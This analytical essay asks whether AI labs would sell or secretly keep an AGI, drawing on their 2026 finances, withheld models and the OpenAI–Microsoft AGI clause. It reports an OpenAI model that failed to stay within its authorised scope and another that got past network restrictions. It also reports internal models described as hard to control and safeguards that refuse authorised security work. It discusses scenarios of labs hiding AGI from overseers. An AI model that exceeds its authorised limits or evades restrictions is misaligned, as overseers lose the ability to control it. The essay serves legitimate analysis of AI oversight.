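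Anthropic has over $130 billion in hand, so it could survive the next year without sales, but it needs sales or some other income to meet its commitments after that. At the third quarter's rate, its sales would bring in about $68 billion a year, close to what it owes in the first 12 months. Its commitments then average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. A company would sign contracts that large only if it expected to earn far more than Anthropic did in 2026.

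A company could in principle earn the income by using an AGI internally, but it would have to do so quickly. Even Tegmark's fictional Omega Team, at the rate it reaches after three months, would earn only about $37 billion a year, roughly half of Anthropic's first-year bill.

In 2026, Anthropic acted like a company trying to sell more. When customers wanted more than its data centres could supply, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* notes that this cost considerably more than compute under its long-term contracts. Anthropic probably would not have paid extra to serve its customers if it were about to turn them away.

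The commitments make Anthropic need income, but they also give it some reason to keep an AI for its own use. Daily Sabah reports that many parts of the agreements require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. When it has to pay for a chip anyway, using that chip for research costs it only the sales it gives up. If Anthropic ever had an AI worth keeping in-house, the contracts would give it an enormous amount of compute to use there.

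Anthropic could also withhold an AGI and live on sales of an older Claude for as long as customers still wanted it.

### OpenAI and its investors

In the spring of 2024 Altman told Stanford students that he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million a year or $50 billion, as long as it could pay the bills (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman doesn’t care how much AGI will cost*). By December 2026, according to press accounts of its finances, OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in the year, about 80% more than it had forecast (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

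| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.57 billion | about $13.5 billion |
| Money in hand at the end of September | $131.8 billion | over $130 billion |
| Commitments to the end of the decade | about $447.5 billion | around $750 billion |

The figures for OpenAI's reserves and commitments come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Anthropic's small loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

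OpenAI expects to take in about $105 billion in revenue in 2027 and burn another $40 billion in cash, so it plans to spend about $145 billion. Without sales, $130 billion would pay for less than 11 months of that spending. In a July presentation, OpenAI forecast that it would burn $278 billion by 2030 even with revenue rising almost tenfold, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. It had raised $122 billion in March and expected to use that up by 2028.

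Investors have to supply the difference, and they watch sales closely. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that in October OpenAI reported annualized revenue (a projection of a year's revenue from recent sales) of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. At the end of November the figure had barely moved and was nearly 20% below the company's forecast. By then OpenAI was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round and had given investors more time. A lab in this position needs sales both for the cash and as evidence to show the next investor.

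Investors sometimes fund a lab that sells nothing. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 on little more than Altman's promise to ask an AGI for a business plan. A lab that had an AGI could show it to a few investors in private. But OpenAI plans to spend more than $1 billion a week in 2027.

### What a month of delay costs

If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by a fifth, holding it back would cost the company about $3.4 billion in revenue a quarter, or $1.1 billion a month. At the margin Tom's Hardware estimated for the first half of the year, the lost profit would be about $750 million a month.

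Anthropic can use a model that it also sells, so keeping the model to itself would make sense only if the compute it took back from customers and the harm from rivals it avoided were together worth at least $750 million a month. That is about three quarters of what it was spending on compute for training, research and internal use.

A revenue gain of a fifth is realistic for a model that customers like. New models helped to raise OpenAI's annualized revenue by about 20% in July 2026, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, which relays the Financial Times, though OpenAI had also been cutting prices. Sales jumped again after GPT-6 came out in September, then stalled, which people familiar with the matter attributed largely to the lukewarm reception of GPT-6.2. A company would lose almost no revenue by holding back a model like GPT-6.2.

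Delaying the sale of an AGI should be very expensive. If it doubled Anthropic's sales, each month of delay would cost the company about $5.7 billion in revenue. A better AI is worth more to customers as well as to its owner, so the company would lose more revenue by refusing to sell it.

The example assumes that Anthropic has the compute to serve the extra demand, which it often lacked in 2026. A company whose chips are all in use can earn more from a new model only by charging more or running it more cheaply, so the first months of a release might bring in much less than a fifth.

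### How long leads last

The cost of waiting to sell depends heavily on how long the company's lead lasts. If the new model earned Anthropic an extra $1.1 billion a month until a rival matched it six months later, selling at once would bring in about $6.8 billion. Waiting three months would halve that amount, and waiting six would reduce it to nothing. With a five-year lead, a six-month wait would cost only a tenth of the total.

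Releasing the model may help rivals catch up, for example by distillation. If that cut the company's lead from six months to five, selling at once would still bring in five months of extra revenue. Keeping the model back also puts existing sales at risk. Once a rival's model is better than anything the company offers, customers begin to leave, and the older Claude that was supposed to fund the company no longer brings in enough to cover its costs.

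Leads in AI have been short. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lag for open-weight models from all countries at about three months. Both estimates are based on an index of test results. A model can do better on tests than at a customer's work, so the commercial lead may be somewhat longer.

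The gaps between the American companies have been even smaller. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3, and paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents so that staff could improve ChatGPT, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. Six months later Anthropic was ahead, but Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that its lead "could be fleeting". Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. thezvi blames the slowdown partly on a run of Claude models that people disliked while OpenAI's were improving. The shortage of compute probably contributed too. By late October thezvi thought Anthropic clearly had the best model again, at least until OpenAI released its next ones.

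All these comparisons are between released models. A lab with a much better unreleased model could have a longer lead than they show, but it couldn't be sure, because its rivals might have unreleased models too.

A company with a short lead could use it to gain a longer-lasting advantage. In *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, published in the business newsletter Stratechery in 2025, Ben Thompson asked Altman whether a site with a billion daily users or the best model would be worth more in five years. Altman chose the site. He compared AGI to the transistor, which became cheap, spread into everything and gave no single company an advantage. If Altman is right, a company's best chance to sign up customers who will stay is while it has the only AGI. However, his prediction that models would become interchangeable excluded those at the "very, very leading edge", which would include the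 first AGI.

### LaMDA and Bard

Google did not need money from its first good chatbot, LaMDA, which it announced in May 2021 and kept almost entirely in-house. From August 2022, some members of the public could try a few narrow demonstrations in an app. Google's managers worried that false or offensive answers could damage its reputation. They may also have worried about search advertising, which earns nothing when a person gets an answer without clicking on a link.

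Google held back its language model LaMDA for 18 months while nobody else had a popular rival to it. Then, on 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google announced Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, on 6 February 2023 and began letting in users from the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Google rushed so much that an advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, its parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

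Google had plenty of cash and the same doubts about the technology as before, so competition alone was enough to make Google release LaMDA. This is weaker evidence about what a company would do with an AGI, because Google had been holding LaMDA back out of caution and wasn't making large profits from using it in-house, so it gave up little by releasing it.

OpenAI later learned something similar from hiding its models' reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek offered a model that showed its reasoning to everyone for free. Altman told Thompson that hiding the feature had let a competitor have "a viral moment", and that the episode changed his mind about what free users should get.

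### Users, staff and gradual release

A company that knows little about law or farming can learn from paying customers what its AI is good for in those fields and where it goes wrong. OpenAI, for example, built ChatGPT after seeing how customers used its earlier models. It had sold access to one of them, GPT-3, since 2020, and the only good business anyone had built on it was writing advertising copy. But developers kept using OpenAI's test page to chat with the models, which showed OpenAI that people wanted a chatbot.

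Learning from users is a good reason to sell AI, but a fairly weak reason to sell the best AI to everyone. The company can learn a lot from users of its second-best model, and more from a few partners who try the best one. An AGI might also work out for itself what a law firm needs, though it would still have to find out what the firm will pay for.

Staff may also push for release. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of LaMDA's engineers, wanted Google to let the public use it. They left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that brought them back. Employees who hold stock also have a financial motive, because a model that nobody outside the company has heard of doesn't raise the share price. But some AI researchers would rather their employer released less.

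OpenAI has also made gradual release a policy. In its February 2023 plan for AGI, it said it wanted to deploy each more powerful system in turn and gain experience with it in the real world. This was mainly to give people and governments time to adapt and write rules, and to avoid having only one chance to get a very powerful system right. Altman made the same case at Stanford, saying OpenAI would not be a good neighbour if it were to "build AGI in a basement" while the world walked along blindfolded.

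Altman says he had already acted on this idea. GPT-4 was finished when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the company had originally planned to launch the chatbot with it. Altman thought a new kind of product and a much better model would be too much of a shock together, so OpenAI released ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5. The choice was commercially lucky, because OpenAI could barely keep its servers running even with the weaker model.

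Between 2022 and 2026, releasing models gradually was also how OpenAI made money from them, so its record doesn't show what it would do if the policy started to cost it money. In its plan, OpenAI also said it would "significantly change" its approach to continuous deployment if release came to do more harm than good, by helping criminals or speeding up an unsafe race. The policy mainly counts against secrecy, and it does less to prevent a long delay that OpenAI announces and explains.

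### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, OpenAI's most important contract, with Microsoft, treated AGI differently from earlier technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording through OpenAI's own announcements. The licence OpenAI offered Microsoft in 2019 covered only pre-AGI technology. Once OpenAI had AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when that had happened.

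This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early. A declaration would free it from the claims of Microsoft, its largest partner, and even threatening to make one could help it negotiate. Microsoft had the opposite interest, since it would lose its rights to the technology just when they became most valuable. The charter's definition of AGI left much open to dispute.

The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed on a more definite test in 2023: OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The test protected Microsoft well, but it was a strange test of intelligence, because an AI that could do any professional's job would fail if it ran at a loss, while a mediocre chatbot might pass if it earned enough from advertising. It also tied AGI to selling, because the easiest way to prove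 that a system can generate $100 billion is to start selling it. OpenAI would still have had some room to argue that it had reached AGI before earning the money, since the reported test depended on what its systems could earn.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI. OpenAI could still make the declaration, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. It would also receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, with no 2030 limit. Press reports put that share at 20%, which would be $7 billion of the $35 billion in revenue expected for 2026. Verification would therefore let OpenAI keep billions of dollars a year that would otherwise go to Microsoft.

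Because of the panel, OpenAI would have had to show its AGI to outside experts to end the payments. To keep the AGI hidden, it would have had to keep paying and keep saying that it had no AGI. Outsiders can therefore learn very little from whether a company under such a contract declares or denies that it has AGI.

The clause ended on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030, with a cap on the total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so neither company gains money any more from whether a model is called AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. On paper, this makes withholding harder, because the 2019 contract let OpenAI keep an AGI from Microsoft, while the 2026 one seems to entitle Microsoft to any AGI that OpenAI turns into a product before 2033. It is unclear from the announcement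 whether a model used only inside OpenAI would count.

Anthropic has similar but looser ties to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three supply it with compute and resell Claude to their own customers, as Hindustan Times notes, and Amazon and Google are among its largest shareholders. If Anthropic stopped selling, it would take a product away from the companies whose data centres it depends on.

### When a company could afford to wait

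Money is the easiest of these pressures to escape. After the share sale, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would take "as long as is necessary" over training and deploying its systems, and that its stronger finances added to its resolve. Shareholders who disagree can do little, because Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share. Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

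Pressure from rivals is harder to escape. thezvi reads the same prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and that any slowdown has to cover the whole industry. Under an industry-wide agreement, a company would lose few customers by holding back a model, because its competitors would be holding theirs back too. A company far ahead of everyone else wouldn't need the agreement. It could keep selling its older model, as Google kept selling search advertising while LaMDA stayed in-house, and customers would have no better alternative.

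An AGI might create these conditions for its owner. If it sped up research enough, the company's lead could grow from months to years, and if in-house use earned enough, the company could pay for its data centres without customers. But both would take time, and the pressure to sell is greatest at the start, when the bills are due and a rival may be only a few months behind.

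## What AI companies have released and held back since 2019

AI companies have held models back despite the pressure to sell. The table lists the best-known cases apart from Google's LaMDA. Each wait for release starts on the day the public learned of the model, except GPT-4's, which starts at the end of training because OpenAI announced and released GPT-4 on the same day.

| Model | Public knowledge | First access | Public's wait, to December 2026 | Stated reason | Internal use |
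|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | Anyone, for a small version; some reporters tried the full one | 9 months for the full model | Fake news and other misuse | Research |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | OpenAI, outside testers, Microsoft | About 7 months | Safety work and improvements | Support, sales, moderation, programming |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | No general release; a successor with blocks after 9 weeks | Cyberattacks | Heavy |
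| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | Everyone for Fable, vetted partners for Mythos | None for Fable; Mythos versions still restricted | Misuse in cybersecurity and biology | Heavy |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | August 2026 | Anthropic staff | No release announced | An exploratory version, never meant for release | Heavy |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | August 2026 | Selected organisations, then subscribers | About 4 weeks; advanced cyber features still restricted | Cyberattacks | Partly paused in August |
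| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | OpenAI staff | No release announced | Reportedly, failure to keep to authorised tasks | Testing |
| Mathematics model (OpenAI) | September 2026 | OpenAI staff | Still unreleased in late November | None reported | Mathematical research |
| Research version of Claude (Anthropic) | August 2026 | Anthropic staff | Still unreleased in late November | None reported | Mathematical research |
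| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | September 2026 | Restricted at first | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. Critics suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time and little in-house use for a program that wrote fluent but nonsensical text, so it wasn't holding GPT-2 back for profit.

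By the time OpenAI released GPT-4, its staff were already using it for customer support, sales and programming. Some of the public had also used it without knowing, because Microsoft had added it to its Bing search engine five weeks earlier without saying which model it was.

Both of those delays ended with the full model being released to the public. In 2026, companies began releasing models with some abilities permanently blocked, and telling the public about models they might never release.

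OpenAI's two Astra models raised different problems. The worry with GPT-6 Astra was that customers would use it for cyberattacks, so OpenAI sold the model but limited its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September. OpenAI couldn't solve that by refusing some requests, because the problem was the model's own behaviour.

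The companies behind the two mathematics models published the results but did not release the models. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that an unreleased research version of Claude made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of certain numbers behave as the hypothesis predicts, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the whole hypothesis while working with Claude. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, two organisations that specialise in Lean, the computer language he wrote the proof in, said the next day that they were confident it was correct.

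Which version of Claude he used is less certain. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that his announcement didn't name the version. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes it as an unreleased research version.

In September, OpenAI's model contributed to a claimed advance on another of the great unsolved problems, and in October OpenAI published 722 of the model's manuscripts. BusinessToday, citing the Guardian, reports that the September effort took $15 million and 10,000 AI systems. No ordinary subscriber could afford that, which may explain why OpenAI didn't sell the whole method. But running the model on a single question could cost much less, so the expense doesn't explain why OpenAI kept the model.

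### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model so far, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that this was because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

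Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could fix such flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

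In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. The first group had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

Most of the model's abilities reached the public quickly. On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released a stronger successor in two forms. The system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks, describes them as two configurations of one model. Anthropic made Fable 5 available for general use, with safeguards that block dangerous tasks in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 lacks those blocks, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. (The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend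 access to both under export-control rules, and later lifted the controls.)

A week before the release, Anthropic had written that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for general access to Mythos-level cyber abilities, and that as far as it knew, nobody else had either. The release was consistent with that statement because Fable 5 doesn't offer those abilities. Its broad safeguards, in the November version, Fable 5.2, block most biology research and attempts to break into a system, even when the system's owner has authorised them. An older Claude model answers those requests instead. Blocking nearly all such requests is easier than telling a defender's from an attacker's. Anthropic has since made the safeguards more selective. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about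 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1.

The unblocked version was still restricted in late 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2. Business customers who haven't applied can still pay for an Anthropic product that uses Mythos 5.2 to scan their code for flaws.

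Other developers may have given the public similar cyber abilities sooner than Anthropic expected. A blogger at ai.rud.is (2026) gave the opinion in August that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, was as capable as Mythos 5 and available to anyone. If that is right, the public had these abilities about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### Compute, cost and fear of copying

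Many people in the industry accepted Anthropic's reason. The independent programmer Simon Willison, for example, titled his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Others thought Anthropic might have other reasons too. Bloomberg, which ipress.ua's *Модель, яка "лякає"* relays in Ukrainian, noted that Mythos was large and expensive to run and that Anthropic could barely meet demand for its existing products. A limited release would also make distillation harder. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, expected the labs' best models to become less public because of scarce compute, economics, competitive advantage and safety.

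The restricted programme did save compute. Even if the partners had used all $100 million of their free access in one quarter, that would have been less than 1% of the roughly $11.5 billion that customers paid Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. A general release would have needed far more compute. But Anthropic was still short of compute after it released Fable 5 to everyone in June, so the shortage alone can't explain the wait unless Fable 5 needed much less compute to run.

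Anthropic's later models may have been cheaper to run than Mythos Preview. By November it was charging $8 and $40 per million tokens for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, about a third of Mythos Preview's price. Anthropic was developing safeguards and reducing costs over the same months, so we can't tell from the dates which it was waiting for.

Fear of copying is a weaker explanation for the restricted release. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to make a model substantially better at high-risk tasks such as coding. Two hundred vetted organisations are much easier to watch for this than millions of accounts. But Anthropic gave up that advantage after nine weeks, when it released Fable 5 and exposed the successor's coding ability to any distiller who could open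 an account.

### A head start for defenders

If attackers and defenders both use AI to look for flaws, giving defenders a stronger model first may not help much. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a game between an AI lab, an attacker and a defender. The lab moves first and can release a new model to everyone at once, withhold it from both sides, or give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker.

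The attacker and the defender then race to exploit or patch the same flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, while the defender has to find the flaw and write, test and ship a patch. Users take about nine weeks to install the patch, and the attacker can study it to learn where the flaw was.

Each step before shipping has a fixed chance of success every week, and a better model raises that chance. A step with a weekly chance of *κ* takes 1/*κ* weeks on average. For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues put the chance of finding a flaw at 0.31 and of building an exploit at 0.26, so an attacker with the model needs

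1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks.

These averages come from the same calculation for a single flaw, using their numbers for the defender and for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. The calculation leaves out attackers who learn from the patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
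| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving everyone the better model increases the attacker's advantage from about a week and a half to three weeks, because both sides work faster but the defender has more steps. If only the defender gets the model, the patch comes before the attack.

The lab chooses the length *W* of the head start, in weeks, to maximise

*U*(*W*) = *u*(*W*) − *cW*,

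where *u* is the defender's welfare, mostly the damage avoided, and *c* is what each week of delay costs the lab. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fight over, the best head start is 24 weeks, or 168 days. It lowers the frequency of attacks in the game from 0.34 to 0.27 compared with an immediate public release. With one flaw, the best head start is about 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also varied the chances of success at random, and some head start was best in 80% to 95% of the trials.

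The argument for a head start is stronger than the argument for making it 168 days long. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five kinds of security expert and estimate the weekly chances from test results, since nobody had measured them. They also had no public data on how much a lab loses by delaying, so they chose a loss from the range in which a head start of intermediate length is best. A larger loss would make the best head start shorter.

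The game also can't show why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, because the lab in the game cares about defenders by assumption and gains nothing from keeping the model to itself. The game has only one lab, whereas in reality a rival could end the head start by releasing a similar model. Counting from 7 April, the 168 days ended on 22 September, and Anthropic was still restricting the unblocked model in November. Anthropic may have been too cautious, or defenders may have needed longer than the game allows.

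Withholding the model from both attackers and defenders doesn't help defenders in this game, since they too have to use the old model. This is a reason to prefer something like Glasswing to keeping a model entirely in-house, an option some people at the AI companies were discussing by November.

### The debate over internal-only models

Mills' Axios article of 24 November 2026 relies on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that researchers were finding these models difficult to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some of the sources thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

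One proposal was to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only inside the companies. This is close to the outcome predicted by the argument about AGI, but the people who described the proposal said the reason was danger, not profit. Several feared that executives would put profit first and release the models anyway. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), neither company had made a formal decision.

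One compromise was to let customers use the models only through products for particular purposes, such as business software or scientific research. That would limit what customers could do with the models but also make them harder to copy. A company that cared only about its lead might choose the same policy.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted stricter safety requirements, which could slow its releases. It had published new measures on 18 November, including a rule to isolate frontier model training from the internet. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

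Neither company published measurements to go with the story, so outsiders can't tell how far ahead the unreleased models were. The mathematical results show that some were very good at mathematics, but don't show how well they would do an accountant's job. It's also unclear how many employees shared the concern. Anthropic and OpenAI had roughly 10,000 employees between them, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits what they said.

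### Safety or advantage

A company may keep a model from the public but use it in-house because it fears misuse or because it wants to protect its lead. To tell which, we have to look for choices that only one of these motives would explain.

| What to look at | If the reason is safety | If the reason is advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities held back | Those that help attackers | Those that help rivals, such as coding and AI research |
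| Who gets early access | People who can reduce the danger, including competitors | Nobody, or only firms that don't compete |
| What happens once safeguards work | The company releases the model | The company keeps waiting |
| Internal use of a model that is hard to control | The company cuts back | Heavy use continues |
| Revenue | The company accepts a loss | Internal use earns more than sales would |

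Fable is the best evidence that Anthropic held back capabilities for safety rather than to protect its research lead. Anthropic blocked Fable's use for cybersecurity and biology but sold everyone its ability to write software, which a rival lab would want most. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on both coding tests. A company that was mainly protecting its research lead would have blocked help with AI development and sold the security features to anyone who would pay. Google's early access to Mythos Preview also fits the safety explanation better.

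Anthropic may still have benefited from the restrictions, which brought it publicity and gave it a reason to work closely with governments and large companies. But these benefits don't depend on Anthropic keeping the model for its own use, so they do little to support the argument that a company would keep AGI to itself.

Heavy internal use of a withheld model is less suspicious when the danger comes from customers. Anthropic acknowledged in its risk report on Mythos Preview that its staff used the model heavily, and a company can reasonably trust its own programmers with a model that it wouldn't give to criminals. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that is hard to control, because such a model can do harm wherever it runs. If a company called a model uncontrollable but still had it write most of the company's code, it would be hard to believe that the company was withholding the model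 for safety.

After one of its research models got past network restrictions, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to unwire.hk. A company interested only in its lead would have been reluctant to lose those 11 days. To prevent theft, Anthropic delayed training its new model by more than a month, according to The Indian Express. That delay is harder to interpret, because a stolen model would both endanger the public and help competitors.

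Outsiders know little about how AI companies use their models internally. In a published letter to Amodei in September, Congressman Greg Casar complained that Anthropic had not said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised limits (Casar, 2026). Without such figures, outsiders cannot easily check whether a company is as careful with its own use as with its customers'.

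The revenue test gives a mixed result for Anthropic. If a general release of Mythos Preview would have raised sales by a fifth, the nine-week wait cost about $1.6 billion in revenue, though the true loss was probably much smaller because compute was scarce. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $2 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them. Some delay is unavoidable if customers are to be treated fairly, but stricter enforcement would be another way to give up revenue for safety.

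OpenAI probably had more to lose when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was about to fall well short of its revenue forecasts. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was protecting an advantage, but it doesn't prove that the motive was safety. Businesses don't want to buy an AI that goes beyond its instructions, and OpenAI might have faced lawsuits if it had sold them one. Even a company that cared about neither public safety nor its research lead might have waited until the product worked.

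Model 2 is the hardest case to explain by safety, partly because Anthropic didn't give safety as its reason. It told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Its staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, longer autonomous tasks, and generating training data. We would expect these uses if a company were keeping its best model to build the next one. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* considers several possible reasons for not releasing it: the model might be specialised or dangerous, or a release might speed up Anthropic's competitors.

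A company may also hold a model back for a more ordinary reason. Preparing it for sale takes work, and the company may prefer to put that work into a later version while its staff use the one they have. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Model 2 was a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller step than Mythos Preview had been in April. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 only 18 days after it disclosed Model 2. If Fable 5.1 was about as good, customers missed very little. If Model 2 was still clearly better, and Anthropic's next internal model is further ahead of what it sells, it becomes more likely that Anthropic is holding models back to keep an advantage. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing scores for Model 2 and Fable 5.1 on the same tests.

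## Whether a withheld AGI could stay secret

Outsiders know that Model 2 exists because Anthropic told them. A company with an AGI might tell nobody, and outsiders would then have to rely on other signs. The harder an AGI is to hide, the more strongly an absence of signs would suggest that no company has one.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that some company has been using an AGI in secret for the past year. If such secrets come out within a year 80% of the time, a year without news lowers the chance to about 2%. If they come out 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%.

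### Kokotajlo's prediction

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that a company could hide an AGI and probably would. Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, from April 2025, predicts that an AGI will by default be "a closely guarded secret for some months". Only a few teams, the company's leaders and its security staff would know what the latest systems could do. Meanwhile the company would use them to automate its research and build stronger ones. (By AGI he means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task, which is a much higher bar than a competent professional.)

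Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically had a new ability for three to nine months before they announced it, and that the leaders of an AGI project would try to keep it secret for longer. They would fear a public backlash and competitors racing harder to catch up, and privately they might also worry about being shut down. He compared them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid the atomic bomb from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. He didn't assume that using an AGI earns more than selling it, so his prediction could hold even if the popular argument is wrong about that.

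Kokotajlo expected the company to tell the White House, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, while one who already knew would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor. He also expected the Chinese government to find out, as the Soviet Union did about the atomic bomb. He conceded that secrecy might fail if an AGI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers.

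*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the same month, presents the prediction as a story. In early 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain keeps its Agent-2 model in-house for research, then does the same with Agent-3. In July, with rivals catching up, it announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public. By September it has a far stronger Agent-4, which the public learns about only when a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*. OpenBrain withholds its best model throughout the story, but it still sells an AGI, so a customer who assumed that nothing on sale could be an AGI would be wrong.

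In 2026 real companies were more open than OpenBrain. Anthropic, for example, was open about Mythos Preview and Model 2. This is only weak evidence against Kokotajlo's view, because nobody has shown that either model met his definition of AGI. The cases are also a biased sample, since they would not include a model that a company successfully hid.

A better check is the usual gap between the models companies use internally and the ones they sell. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites a METR report on February and March 2026, which found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. That is shorter than Kokotajlo's range, but an average can hide a few much longer gaps, and METR could count only the models it knew about.

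### Leaks and departing staff

The number of people who know matters more than how loyal they are. Suppose that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of telling a reporter, and that they decide independently. If *n* people know, the chance that at least one talks within six months is

1 − 0.999^(6*n*).

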